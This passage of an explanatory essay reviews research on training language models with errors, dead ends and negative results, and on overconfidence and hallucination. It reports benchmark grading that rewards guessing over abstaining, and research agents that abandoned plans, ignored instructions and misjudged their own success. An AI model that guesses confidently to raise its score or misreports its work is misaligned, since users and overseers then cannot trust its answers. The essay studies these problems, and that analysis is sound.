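The researchers would also have to compare pages of the same format. Suppose all the dead ends were in forum threads, and filtering cut those threads from 10 to 5 percent of the text. That alone would lower the rate from 50 to 25 dead ends per million words, so only the further drop to 20 could reflect which threads the filter kept. With 20 dead ends, chance could easily produce a difference of five, so a real count would need a much larger sample.

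For rewriting, researchers need to compare each original page with its new version instead. To track hedges, they could follow *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026), which compares AI-drafted medical notes with the final versions clinicians approved, using a list of 536 terms. Reviewers judged that 386 of the terms make a statement less certain and 46 make it more certain. For dead ends, researchers could adapt the method of *InfoLossQA* (2024), in which annotators write a question about each fact that a simplified text leaves out. For the student's thread, one question would be "Did rinsing the film solve the problem?" In the original, the answer is no. A rewritten page could keep that answer, omit it, or wrongly imply that rinsing worked. Researchers should count the last two outcomes separately because only the wrong answer would teach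 a model something false.

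## Experiments that train models on errors, failures and dead ends

Keeping dead ends in a corpus is worthwhile only if models learn something from them. They could learn the habit of noticing that an approach is failing and switching to another. They could also learn facts, for example that weighing doesn't work for thin film under a lot of slime. Most experiments on the habit use puzzles and school mathematics, because a computer can check every answer. The experiments on facts come mainly from chemistry.

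### One puzzle, with and without its dead end

Several of these experiments use Countdown, a game in which the player combines a few given numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. If the numbers are 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target is 32, an attempt might read:

> 25 + 3 + 4 = 32, but that leaves out the 30, and I have to use every number. 32 is also 8 × 4, so I need to make 8 from 25, 30 and 3. 30 − 25 = 5, and 5 + 3 = 8. So (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32.

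The same solution without the dead end is:

> 32 is 8 × 4, so I need to make 8 from 25, 30 and 3. 30 − 25 = 5, and 5 + 3 = 8. So (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32.

The short version is just as correct, and most editors would prefer it. But it omits the tempting wrong answer, why that answer is wrong, and the point where the writer changes course, which is called backtracking.

### Why one model improved and another didn't

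*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) uses Countdown to investigate why reinforcement learning improves some models much more than others. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the answers, and training makes the text of high-scoring attempts more probable. Two small base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, started with similarly low scores and went through the same 250 steps of this training. Qwen finished at about 60 percent and Llama at about 30 percent.

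The researchers looked for four behaviours in the models' answers: backtracking, checking intermediate results, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama even before reinforcement learning. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters showed more of them than the one with 3 billion, but still seldom backtracked.

A low starting rate matters because reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that appears in successful attempts. Gandhi and colleagues sampled four attempts per puzzle. If a hypothetical model backtracks in 1 percent of its attempts, the chance that at least one of four contains backtracking is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4 percent. If it backtracks in 20 percent, the chance is 59 percent. Training can therefore fail to reinforce a rare behaviour even if it works.

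To test whether the behaviours caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues gave Llama extra training before repeating the reinforcement learning. In one set of tests, the extra training used 1,000 Countdown attempts written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Llama's extra training | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| Countdown attempts with all four behaviours | As good as Qwen or better |
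| The same behaviours, but only wrong final answers | The same as with correct answers |
| Countdown attempts with empty or filler reasoning | About 30–35% |
| Mathematical web text rich in the behaviours | About as good as Qwen |
| Mathematical web text with few of the behaviours | Limited improvement |

The filler text made some of the examples as long as the real attempts, so length alone doesn't explain the gain.

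For the tests with web text, Gandhi and colleagues used a larger model, Qwen-2.5-32B, to examine 200,000 random documents from two mathematical corpora, OpenWebMath and FineMath. Backtracking and checking were rare even there, as one would expect if mathematicians leave failed attempts out of their proofs. The researchers then selected one set of documents that contained the behaviours and a control set that contained few of them. Qwen-2.5-32B rewrote each selected document as a question, a line of thought and an answer. Each set came to 8.3 million tokens, about a millionth of the text used to pretrain OLMo 3.

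The rewriting makes this result hard to apply to human text. The instructions for the behaviour-rich set required Qwen-2.5-32B to include the behaviours in the rewritten thoughts, while those for the control set did not, so some of the backtracking may have come from the model rather than from the people who wrote the web pages. The experiment is good evidence that a small amount of text with plenty of backtracking can prepare a model for reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show that the original pages would have worked, and it covers only small models playing one game.

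### Wrong answers that help and wrong answers that harm

A later experiment seems to contradict the finding that wrong answers work as well as correct ones. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026) had a small Llama model write several solutions to each of about 7,000 school mathematics problems. Each solution followed a different strategy from George Pólya's book *How to Solve It*, such as working backwards or introducing an extra quantity. They trained the model on its own solutions and then applied reinforcement learning.

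With 16 correct solutions per problem, the model solved an average of 48.1 percent of the problems in six harder benchmarks, compared with 44.2 percent for reinforcement learning alone. A problem counted as solved if any of 64 attempts was right. With solutions that followed the strategies but ended in wrong answers, the model did worse than with reinforcement learning alone on all six benchmarks.

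One possible explanation is that the two teams used different kinds of wrong answer. Claude's Countdown attempts ended in wrong answers but included places where a failure was recognized and something else was tried. RRV and colleagues selected solutions that followed a strategy, whether or not the text identified its failure, so much of their text may have consisted of plain errors rather than dead ends. But Gandhi and colleagues used only 1,000 examples and tested the model on the same game, while RRV and colleagues used many more and tested it on harder problems. These differences could also explain the results, and neither experiment separates the explanations.

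RRV and colleagues also derive a reason why knowing several approaches helps. Suppose a model gives one next token nearly all of the probability, leaving only ε for the others. If an attempt with that token scores A above average, one training step of size η changes the token's probability by about

ηA × ε².

If the model instead divides the probability evenly between N tokens, the change is about

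ηA × (1/N)(1 − 1/N).

With ε = 0.01, the first expression is 0.0001 × ηA. With two equally likely tokens, the second is 0.25 × ηA, or 2,500 times as large. A model trained on only one way to start a solution is therefore slow to change, even if that start often fails. When an attempt scores badly, most of the probability it loses goes to other options that were already likely, and training on text that shows several approaches gives the model such options.

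### Putting errors into the pretraining text

Gandhi and colleagues added backtracking late in training. In an earlier experiment, Ye, Xu and colleagues put errors into pretraining from the start (*Physics of Language Models*, 2024). They reasoned that people who notice a mistake while writing an article delete it, so the web contains few errors followed immediately by corrections.

The researchers generated school-style problems in which some quantities depend on others. A common mistake is to start calculating a quantity before the ones it depends on are known, such as trying to find the total number of backpacks in a school before the number of classrooms. At each step of a correct solution, a program inserted such a mistake with a chosen probability, followed by a marker that meant "go back" and then the correct step.

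Two models trained on problems needing at most 15 operations were tested on problems needing 23. The model trained on error-free solutions was right 78 percent of the time, and the model trained with an error probability of one half was right 94 percent of the time. Both trained on the same number of tokens, so the one trained with errors saw fewer problems.

Ye and colleagues point out that the errors are spread over many possibilities, so training on them need not make a model err more often. Suppose a step has two correct continuations and eight wrong ones. If half of the steps begin with an error, each correct continuation appears 25 percent of the time and each wrong one about 6 percent, so a model that picks likely continuations will still choose a correct one. Models trained with an error probability of 20 percent went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, even on long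 problems.

Ye and colleagues then tried adding the skill later, by taking a model pretrained on error-free solutions and training a small number of extra parameters on the text with errors. This didn't work nearly as well. Adjusting all of the parameters did work, but it required about as much training as pretraining itself. They concluded that such text belongs in pretraining. The Countdown results weaken that conclusion, because 1,000 examples followed by reinforcement learning were enough for a model already trained on a wide range of text.

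Training on dead ends can also teach a bad way of searching. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct test of deleting dead ends. A program searched for solutions to 500,000 Countdown puzzles, recorded every step including the wrong ones, and solved 57 percent. The researchers trained one small model on these records and another on only the solved puzzles, with each record cut down to the steps that led to the answer.

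The researchers then tested both models on new puzzles with equal computing time. The model trained with dead ends wrote one long search, while the model trained without them wrote many short answers and was counted as successful if any was right. On Countdown, the model trained without dead ends did better. It had found more efficient methods, while the other model copied the program's inefficient search and didn't improve when the researchers made it larger. The model trained with dead ends did better on Sudoku, which needs longer chains of guesses.

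After reinforcement learning, the model trained with dead ends solved nearly 70 percent of the Countdown puzzles, more than the program whose records it had learned from. The other model got better at answering on the first try, but its answers became so similar that further tries added little. In these experiments by Qin and colleagues, dead ends were therefore more useful as preparation for reinforcement learning than as a method to copy.

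### Some self-correction comes from ordinary web text

Some text that teaches models to question errors survives editorial selection. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), researchers at Essential AI tested 40 partly trained versions of OLMo 2 models on six sets of tasks in mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge. They gave each model a question and reasoning that contained a deliberate error and ended in the word "Wait". In 231 of the 240 combinations of model version and task set, the model got at least one answer right despite the error. When the faulty reasoning was the model's own, it did so in 154.

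One correct answer is a low threshold, since most of the sets contained hundreds or thousands of questions. The researchers also counted every correct answer as reflection, whether or not the model mentioned the error. The trend is more informative. With more pretraining, the models more often pointed out errors and recovered from other people's errors.

Models made less progress on their own errors. On school mathematics, the amount of pretraining (on a logarithmic scale) correlated at 0.75 with how often models pointed out these errors, but at only 0.26 with how often they then got the right answer. Part of the reason is that the researchers deliberately used hard questions, which every version of a model had failed.

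OLMo 2's pretraining text is mostly filtered web pages, so filtered text still contains enough for a model to learn to spot some errors when prompted. This surprised the researchers, who did not establish which text was responsible. Forum arguments and worked corrections in textbooks are plausible sources, but testing this would require removing each one and training again.

### Failed crystals

Failed experiments have been useful as scientific data. In the best-known example, Raccuglia and colleagues (2016) used a decade of records from the chemist Alexander Norquist's laboratory at Haverford College in Pennsylvania. According to Scientific American's *Lab Failures Turn to Gold in Search for New Materials*, they compiled nearly 4,000 attempts to make crystals containing vanadium and selenium. Many of the attempts had failed and were recorded only in notebooks.

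The team described each attempt by nearly 300 properties and trained a program on this numerical data to predict which conditions would produce crystals. The program was a classifier, not a language model. In laboratory tests with new combinations of ingredients, the program's suggested conditions worked 89 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for the chemists' own. ChemistryViews reports that the program's success rate didn't depend on how closely the new ingredients resembled the old ones.

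The 11-point gap compares the program with chemists, not with the same program trained without failures, so it doesn't measure how much the failures helped. Still, a program needs examples of both successes and failures to learn to separate them, so this method would have been impossible with published successes alone.

The team also turned the program's predictions into a flowchart and drew three hypotheses from it. One was that sodium's behaviour in the mixture became important when the organic ingredient's electric charge was hard to distort, which the chemists had not expected from their own experience. The study also suggests that records of failure can be useful without explanations if there are thousands of similar attempts and each record includes the conditions.

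### Failed reactions and a language model

In a more recent study, *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025) started with a language model that treats chemical formulas as text and predicts a reaction's product from its starting materials. The model had been trained on about 396,000 reactions from US patents, which mostly report successes. The first test involved reactions that attach an atom such as bromine to a ring-shaped molecule. These reactions succeed when the atom attaches at the right position.

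The researchers compared two ways of training the model further. Ordinary fine-tuning used only successful reactions. Reinforcement learning used both successful and failed reactions to train a second program, which then scored the model's predictions.

| Successes in training | Failures in training | Fine-tuning on successes | Reinforcement learning with failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 748 | 54.9% | 58.6% |
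| 220 | 748 | 68.5% | 63.2% |

Fine-tuning didn't use the failures, though they were available in both rows. With 22 successes, fine-tuning gave no improvement over the original model, while reinforcement learning with failures added 3.6 percentage points. With 220 successes, the version that used failures did 5.3 points worse than fine-tuning. Going from 22 to 220 successes improved fine-tuning by 13.6 points, so adding 198 successes helped much more than adding 748 failures.

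Even the gain of 3.6 points is hard to attribute to the failures, because the researchers changed the training method along with the data. Results also varied between five random divisions of the data, with poor results on one. The researchers also made the failures in this test by moving the atom to a wrong position, rather than collecting them from a laboratory. They could do this only because chemists already know the right position.

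Toniato and colleagues then used real results from laboratories that screen many combinations of chemicals and conditions. They counted a reaction as a failure if it produced almost none of the intended product. With a tenth of the successes, adding reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 61.0 to 64.4 percent on the validation data, but by only 1.4 points on the final test data. With all the successes, accuracy rose from 87.7 to 89.1 percent. Failures can therefore still help when successes are plentiful, though the gains were small.

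Some claims about the value of failed experiments go further than these results support. A columnist in Chemistry World writes that a good machine learning model "absolutely requires negative results". That is true of a program like Raccuglia's, which has to tell failed experiments from successful ones, but Toniato's model learned well from successes alone when it had a few hundred of them. The case for training on failures is strongest in new areas of chemistry, where successes are scarce and failed attempts are common.

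Chemists may also be able to generate some of the missing failures. The review *Boosting Computational Catalysis and Chemical Reactivity with Artificial Intelligence* describes recent work in which generated failures helped models tell reactive from unreactive chemicals. Such models can suggest further reactions that are likely to fail, and automated equipment can test them. Another review, *Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation*, notes that reaction datasets also leave out details such as how chemists purified and mixed the ingredients. Those details often explain why a reaction failed, and a program can't generate them from the formulas.

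### Models can make their own dead ends

A serious objection to collecting human dead ends for training is that machines can generate them. A model in reinforcement learning produces millions of failed attempts, and a checker identifies them. Developers can also train new models on older models' reasoning, including the backtracking. Even the experiments that support training on dead ends needed few human ones. Claude wrote the Countdown attempts for Gandhi and colleagues, and programs generated the errors for Ye and colleagues and the searches for Qin and colleagues. Ye and colleagues also found that inserting a random later step as a fake mistake worked nearly as well as carefully designed errors.

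Mathematical results from 2026 make the objection much stronger. Models trained on the filtered record proved conjectures that had been open for decades, and AI also contributed to the proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that a Polymath group hopes to make readable. Mathematicians leave failed attempts out of their papers more thoroughly than almost anyone. If models needed those attempts to learn how to search for a proof, the handicap should have been most obvious in mathematics.

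Two 2025 papers suggest that reinforcement learning still depends on what the model learned beforehand. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* used artificial reasoning tasks to separate the effects of each stage. With the same total computing, adding a stage of training between pretraining and reinforcement learning improved results on the hardest unfamiliar tasks by 10.8 percent over reinforcement learning alone. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* reports that reinforcement learning failed on difficult puzzles such as Sudoku, both alone and after training on short worked solutions. It succeeded when models first trained on searches with up to ten backtracks. A program also wrote those searches, so the result supports including backtracking in training data but gives no reason to collect it from people.

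Ordinary human text can also help where reinforcement learning falls short. *Where RL Breaks* (2026) used short word sequences associated with a model's failures to find related text in the pretraining corpus, then trained the base model on that text before reinforcement learning. This worked better than training on the same amount of randomly chosen text in 10 of 11 settings, with a 2.0-point advantage on one school mathematics test. But the researchers chose the text for its connection to the model's failures, not because it described dead ends.

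The objection therefore refutes the claim that models need human dead ends to learn to backtrack, but it doesn't show that records of those dead ends would have been useless. No one has published a comparison between the models behind the 2026 proofs and identical models trained on more human dead ends. The leading companies also keep most details of their training text private, so it may already include such records.

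### What human dead ends could still add

Mathematics also offers faster feedback than most research. A computer can check a proof in Lean almost at once, so a model can quickly try an approach, find that it fails and move on. The packaging-film group has to wait 90 days for a result, which allows about four rounds of experiments a year. Practice at Countdown can teach a model to abandon a failing method, but not that slime weighs more than the plastic the bacteria remove, because someone has to weigh the film to find that out.

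A capable model might predict that slime would be a problem. Predicting that rinsing and drying don't help would be much harder, and identifying which of twenty plausible problems occurred would be harder still. If the student's notebook entry were in the training text, or available to a search tool, the next group could get a warning from the model before spending a week on the same method.

A human record can also give the reason for a failure, which helps a reader judge where the method might still work. If weighing failed because a film was too thin, for example, it might still work on a thicker one. Most generated dead ends don't include a reason. The marker used by Ye and colleagues meant only that a step was wrong, and the failed reactions in Toniato's first test showed only a wrong product. The Haverford results suggest that thousands of comparable attempts can partly make up for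 missing reasons, but most laboratories don't have that many.

This benefit is plausible but largely untested. None of these experiments trains a language model on dead ends as researchers originally described them and then measures whether it gives better advice on new research. A direct test could use a large set of laboratory notebooks and four copies of one base model. One copy would train on the complete notebooks, a second on the notebooks without the failed attempts, and a third on the notebooks with the failed attempts but not the reasons they failed. The fourth would train on the same text as the second, plus backtracking written by another model. All four would train on the same number of tokens and then go through the same reinforcement learning.

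The researchers would then describe proposed methods from later projects and ask each copy which would fail and why. The projects would need to be recent enough that none of the training text included their outcomes. Some of the methods should be ones that worked despite resembling earlier failures, because a model that simply predicted failure more often would do well on a test made up only of failures. If the complete notebooks gave no advantage over the model-written backtracking, the objection from reinforcement learning would apply to laboratory work as well as to mathematics. If they gave an advantage over the notebooks without reasons, that would show that it is worth asking researchers to write down why they gave up on a method.

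## Whether the missing record makes models overconfident

People make two claims about how one-sided training text affects a model's confidence. The first is that models overrate research ideas because the literature reports mostly successes. For example, a model might give a new bacterium an 80 percent chance of digesting the packaging film when only 30 percent of such attempts succeed. The second is that models rarely say "I don't know" because authors rarely write it. A model asked which company supplied the film might name one at random. A model could have either fault without the other, so each claim needs its own evidence.

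### Few null hypotheses

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study bearing on the first claim. The researchers collected 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and used a language model to extract each paper's research puzzle, background and hypotheses. They then gave 26 models only the puzzle and background and asked for new hypotheses. They used a classifier to count null hypotheses, which predict no effect, no relationship or no difference. Human authors seldom proposed null hypotheses, and every model proposed them even less often, including two that could search the web.

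Bao and colleagues attribute their result to the file drawer problem. Scientists rarely publish null findings, so models rarely see the reasoning that goes with them. The result is consistent with this explanation, but they didn't test it by comparing models trained on different text. The human hypotheses also came from finished papers, so some authors may have added a null hypothesis after finding no effect, while the models saw only the background. And people who ask for research ideas usually want an effect to look for, so a model may have learned in post-training to leave null hypotheses out.

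Proposing few null hypotheses also doesn't imply overconfidence, because a researcher can propose that the bacterium digests the film and still think the idea has a one-in-ten chance of being right.

The ratings in the same study are closer to a test of confidence. In it, 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas based on their own papers, including how likely each idea was to be true. Three models rated the ideas on the same nine-point scale. The models' ratings clustered in the upper middle regardless of what the scientists thought, and no model's ratings correlated with the scientists' at more than 0.35. Models that rate nearly every idea fairly highly will overrate the bad ones, but they will also underrate the best.

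However, scientists' opinions are an imperfect standard. Scientists thought ideas were more likely to be true the more those ideas resembled their own hypotheses, and nobody ran the studies to find out who was right. Training after pretraining can also improve the models' poor agreement with scientists. Bao and colleagues trained a small model further on the scientists' ratings. In biology, it then agreed with a scientist about which idea was more probable 67 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for the best existing model on the same measure.

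Bao and colleagues also looked for an effect on the literature, using nearly 39 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. The share of abstracts with no null claims had been falling, but it rose sharply after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The rise was larger in medicine, where researchers use AI more. If chatbots caused this, future training text will be more one-sided than today's.

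This is a before-and-after comparison of two fields, and other things also changed, possibly including which papers the database covers. Even if chatbots are responsible, they may have removed null results from abstracts without changing what researchers found or reported in the full text. Comparing papers by heavy and light users of AI in the same field and year would be more informative. A simulation in the study can't settle the question, because it assumes that AI use suppresses null results and then calculates the damage.

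### Tested and inactive, or never tested

NegBioDB, a database of 32.9 million negative biomedical results, includes a test of whether language models can recognize documented negative results. Given a pair, such as a drug and a protein, the model must classify it as one that researchers tested and found nothing or one they never tested. The developers ran the test on five models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, and scored the answers on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

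| Type of pair | Where the records are | Models' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Drug and protein | Mostly in databases behind search forms | At most 0.18 |
| Two proteins | On public web pages and in bulk downloads | 0.33 to 0.44 |
| Drug and disease, in clinical trials | In a public registry, news reports and medical papers | 0.48 to 0.56 |

If half the pairs were untested and the models made both kinds of error equally often, a score of 0.18 would mean 59 percent of answers were right, and 0.56 would mean 78 percent.

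The developers conclude that scores depend on how much of the data a crawler can reach. Three fields are too few to establish this, but the protein results support it. Models recognised 40 to 79 percent of tested protein pairs from before 2015 and 2 to 24 percent of those from after 2020. The scores for the later pairs are so far below half that they suggest the models usually answered "never tested" when they didn't recognise a pair.

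That is a sensible default, so the test provides little evidence about overconfidence. Even a perfect understanding of chemistry wouldn't reveal whether anyone has tested a pair, because that depends on the history of research. The results are evidence that models know more about failures when records of those failures are easy to collect, but not that a model overrates a drug's chances because the records are missing. Lee has proposed a more direct test, in which models would predict the outcomes of completed clinical trials, but hasn't run it.

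### The "null result gap"

*Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) tries to quantify the problem with a "null result gap", which is the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful minus the share that are "true or successfully replicating". For psychology, Chauhan assumes the first share is 92 percent and takes the second from a project that repeated 100 studies and replicated about 36 percent of them. The gap is therefore 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. Chauhan roughly estimates the gap at 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology.

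The definition treats a failed replication as a false hypothesis, but a replication can also fail because it was too small or because conditions differed. The earlier formula for the share of positive results, with π now standing for the share of original findings that are true, gives

0.36 = π × power + (1 − π) × 0.05.

If the replications had 80 percent power, 41 percent of the findings were true and the gap is 0.51. If they had 60 percent power, 56 percent were true and the gap is 0.36. The literature is too positive in both cases, but how much depends on the power of the replications, which the definition leaves out.

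Chauhan then argues that AI systems for research widen the gap in three stages, when they retrieve papers, write about them and evaluate the resulting ideas. Each stage has a multiplier, and their product is

1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 ≈ 2.18.

Chauhan chose these multipliers rather than measuring them, and describes them as rounded, conservative translations of findings from related research, but the translations are loose. The retrieval multiplier is based partly on the TESS finding that strong results were more likely to be published, but the gap already includes publication bias, so the multiplier counts that bias a second time. The evaluation multiplier is based partly on models' tendency to prefer whichever of two answers comes first, which isn't a preference for positive results.

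The formula also can't show a reduction in bias, because it requires every multiplier to be at least 1. If an evaluation stage caught half of the exaggeration, its multiplier would be 0.5 and the product would be 0.91, meaning the system would slightly reduce the bias. Chauhan shows that smaller multipliers of 1.2, 1.15 and 1.1 still give 1.52, but any multipliers above 1 would show amplification. The figure of 2.18 is best read as an illustration of how small biases could compound.

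The mechanism is plausible. Chauhan gives the example of ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it. A large replication across many laboratories found little support for the effect, but a system that retrieved only the earlier papers could still propose new treatments based on it, even if no stage invented a fact. Better retrieval would fix this problem because the replication was published. The example therefore doesn't involve a missing record, which would be harder to deal with.

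Neither number measures what a model believes. Training text also includes replication projects, studies of publication bias, and decades of complaints about the problems they examine. A model that has learned from this text could discount published successes, as experienced researchers do.

### Research agents and their dead ends

If models overrate ideas because their training data includes too few failures, they should have trouble giving up on a failing project. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* examined this with "shadow evaluations". Its researchers took the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. The papers' original authors reviewed the results and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

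The agents handled the engineering well but were bad at backing out of dead ends. They reran experiments and added checks, but neither abandoned its overall approach and started again. One had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods. After encouraging early results with the first, it ignored the others and stopped exploring within five hours. The other agent tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours on weak evidence, and spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that no solution existed.

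An AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance and found many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. A run with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had many of the same problems.

These results don't identify a cause, because no two agents differed only in their training text. The task required a paper and gave the agents no way to report failure, which may explain the negative-results paper. The agents also lost track of their instructions over several days and left more than half of their budgets for model use unspent. The researchers disagree about whether the underlying problem was a lack of creativity, poor judgment or an inability to let go of an early conclusion.

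The direction of the errors also fits poorly with the first claim. A model trained on too many success stories should keep pursuing its exciting ideas, but these agents dropped their most ambitious hypotheses too soon and were overconfident about negative conclusions. One could reply that the literature also omits how researchers rescue failing projects, so the missing record could explain giving up too early as well. But if the missing record can explain both keeping an idea and dropping it, neither behaviour is evidence that the missing record is the cause.

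The study is also small, with only two questions and five runs, including pilots. Both models have successors, so the results show what went wrong in mid-2026 rather than what agents can do now.

### Errors from text without errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer a well-developed alternative to the second claim, about "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, they argue that models would state falsehoods even if every sentence in their training text were true. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

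Their argument compares writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are plausible errors. Any language model can take this test, because one can count a statement as "true" whenever the model gives it a probability above some threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − V/E − δ.

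V is the largest number of acceptable answers to any question, and E is the smallest number of plausible wrong ones. For a birthday, V is 2 (the right date and "I don't know") and E is 364, so V/E is only about 0.005. The last term, δ, measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text at that threshold, and pretraining tends to make it small.

A person's birthday can't be worked out from their name. If the date isn't in the training text, the model can't tell the right one from the 364 wrong ones, and its error rate on the test approaches one half. The formula then gives an error rate close to 100 percent when the model writes such dates. Spelling, by contrast, follows patterns, so a model can recognise and avoid spelling mistakes.

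How many errors this causes depends on how often questions concern facts the model hasn't seen. Kalai and colleagues estimate that frequency from the share of facts that appear exactly once in the text, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 percent of the birthday statements in a corpus give a birthday that appears nowhere else in it, roughly 20 percent of further statements from the same source would give birthdays missing from the corpus. A base model should therefore get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

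*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the 2026 version of the work, published in *Nature* by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, keeps this distinction between one-off details and recurring patterns. The proof applies most clearly to arbitrary facts such as birthdays. It applies much less to research predictions. Whether a bacterium digests a film, for example, is less arbitrary because chemistry gives some clues.

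### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to do this, because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined graded answers this way.

They propose deducting points for wrong answers and telling the model the size of the deduction. If a model should answer only when its confidence is above t, the deduction is t/(1 − t). The table shows the expected score for a guess that has a 20 percent chance of being right. For example, the score in the third row is 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6. Abstaining always scores 0.

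| Confidence needed to answer | Points lost for a wrong answer | Expected score for the guess | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.2 | Guess |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0 | Either |
| 50% | 1 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 75% | 3 | −2.2 | Abstain |
| 90% | 9 | −7.0 | Abstain |

(The 2025 paper gives a deduction of 2 for the 75 percent threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

Penalizing wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets eight of them right. The guesser wins by 68 to 60 under ordinary grading, but loses by 36 to 60 with one point off for each wrong answer.

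*Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's plain-language account of the work, concedes that evaluations don't directly cause the errors. They influence models indirectly, because developers choose training methods that raise scores and because rewards in post-training work like the tests. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same argument and adds that rewarding long, confident answers pushes a model towards inventing detailed claims.

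This explanation would apply just as well if the training text contained millions of admissions of ignorance, because saying "I don't know" would still lower the model's score. But Kalai and colleagues prove only that guessing is the best strategy under such grading. They don't measure how much of any real model's overconfidence comes from the grading.

### Calibration before and after post-training

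If a shortage of admissions of ignorance made models overconfident, base models should already be overconfident, since they have learned only from the corpus. The best-known evidence suggests they are not. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's 2023 results for GPT-4, which show how often the model was right at each level of confidence on multiple-choice questions. The base model was well calibrated, so answers it gave a 70 percent probability were right about 70 percent of the time. After reinforcement learning, its calibration was clearly worse.

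Pretraining itself tends to produce this kind of calibration. If a model consistently gave too much probability to the continuations it rated most likely, lowering those probabilities would improve its predictions of the text, and training would keep lowering them until that no longer helped.

GPT-4 is only one model, from 2023, and companies seldom release the base versions of their best models, so outsiders can't check whether the pattern holds in 2026. The argument about scaling still applies to any model pretrained to predict text. There is also newer evidence about finished models. The researchers who ran the shadow evaluations report that, in their own tests of agents, leading models succeed at tasks more often than before but are still poor at telling whether they have succeeded.

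Good calibration on exam questions is compatible with the first claim, because a base model's probabilities match its training text rather than the world. The text and the world mostly agree on exam questions. They probably don't in psychology, where standard papers support their hypotheses much more often than registered reports do. Given the opening of a standard psychology paper, a perfectly calibrated base model should assign a 96 percent chance that the hypothesis will be supported. That probability is correct for the paper but could be far too high for a study that nobody has run yet.

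This is the best argument that the missing record could make a model overrate research ideas, and more careful pretraining on the same papers wouldn't fix the problem. But it doesn't show that chatbots overrate them. Giving a user a forecast is a different task from predicting the next line of a journal article, and a model that has learned the difference between standard papers and registered reports could use the lower rate from registered reports.

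### Models that can abstain

Models differ widely in how often they admit ignorance, although their developers draw on much of the same web text. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, from July 2026, asked 57 models about 200 invented microbial species and told them they could answer "NA" if they didn't know the species. Across all the models, 66 percent of the answers were correct refusals and 33.6 percent assigned a property to an invented species.

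| Model | Invented species it correctly treated as unknown |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 97.5% |
| Grok 4 | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8% |

A shortage of admissions of ignorance in web text can't easily explain a range from 8 to 99.5 percent. Differences in post-training are a more likely cause, though the models also differ in size and in their exact training text. GPT-5 nano did slightly better than the much larger GPT-5, so abstaining well here didn't require knowing more microbiology.

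The test was easy, however. It offered "NA" as an answer and used only invented names, so a model that always chose "NA" would have got a perfect score. Real questions are a mix of ones a model can answer and ones it can't.

Some leading models of 2026 still guessed often on such a mixture. The website Live in the Future, a weak source for this, reports "hallucination rates" of 86 percent for GPT-5.5, 50 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 on a factual test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. GPT-5.5 also answered 57 percent of the questions correctly, so its rate must be the share of the other 43 percent that it got wrong instead of abstaining. That comes to about 37 wrong answers and six abstentions per 100 questions. GPT-5.5 therefore gave about 0.65 false answers for every correct one, not 1.51 as the website claims.

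All three models now have successors, so these rates are out of date. The differences between the rates are more useful, because they show that developers of equally advanced models had reached very different balances between guessing and abstaining.

Researchers can also change the balance without new training text. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) studied the internal activity that leads a model to answer rather than abstain. Moderately adjusting that activity reduced unwarranted answers in all ten open models tested. The rate fell from 38 to about 15 percent in a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, but only from 43 to 41 percent in a Gemma model of the same size. Much larger adjustments mostly undid the improvement. The models evidently had some unused ability to abstain.

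That fits the earlier finding that models can usually identify open research questions, but their ordinary answers seldom indicate that a question is open. In both cases, the models had learned more in training about what was unknown than their answers showed.

### The same corpus with every admission added

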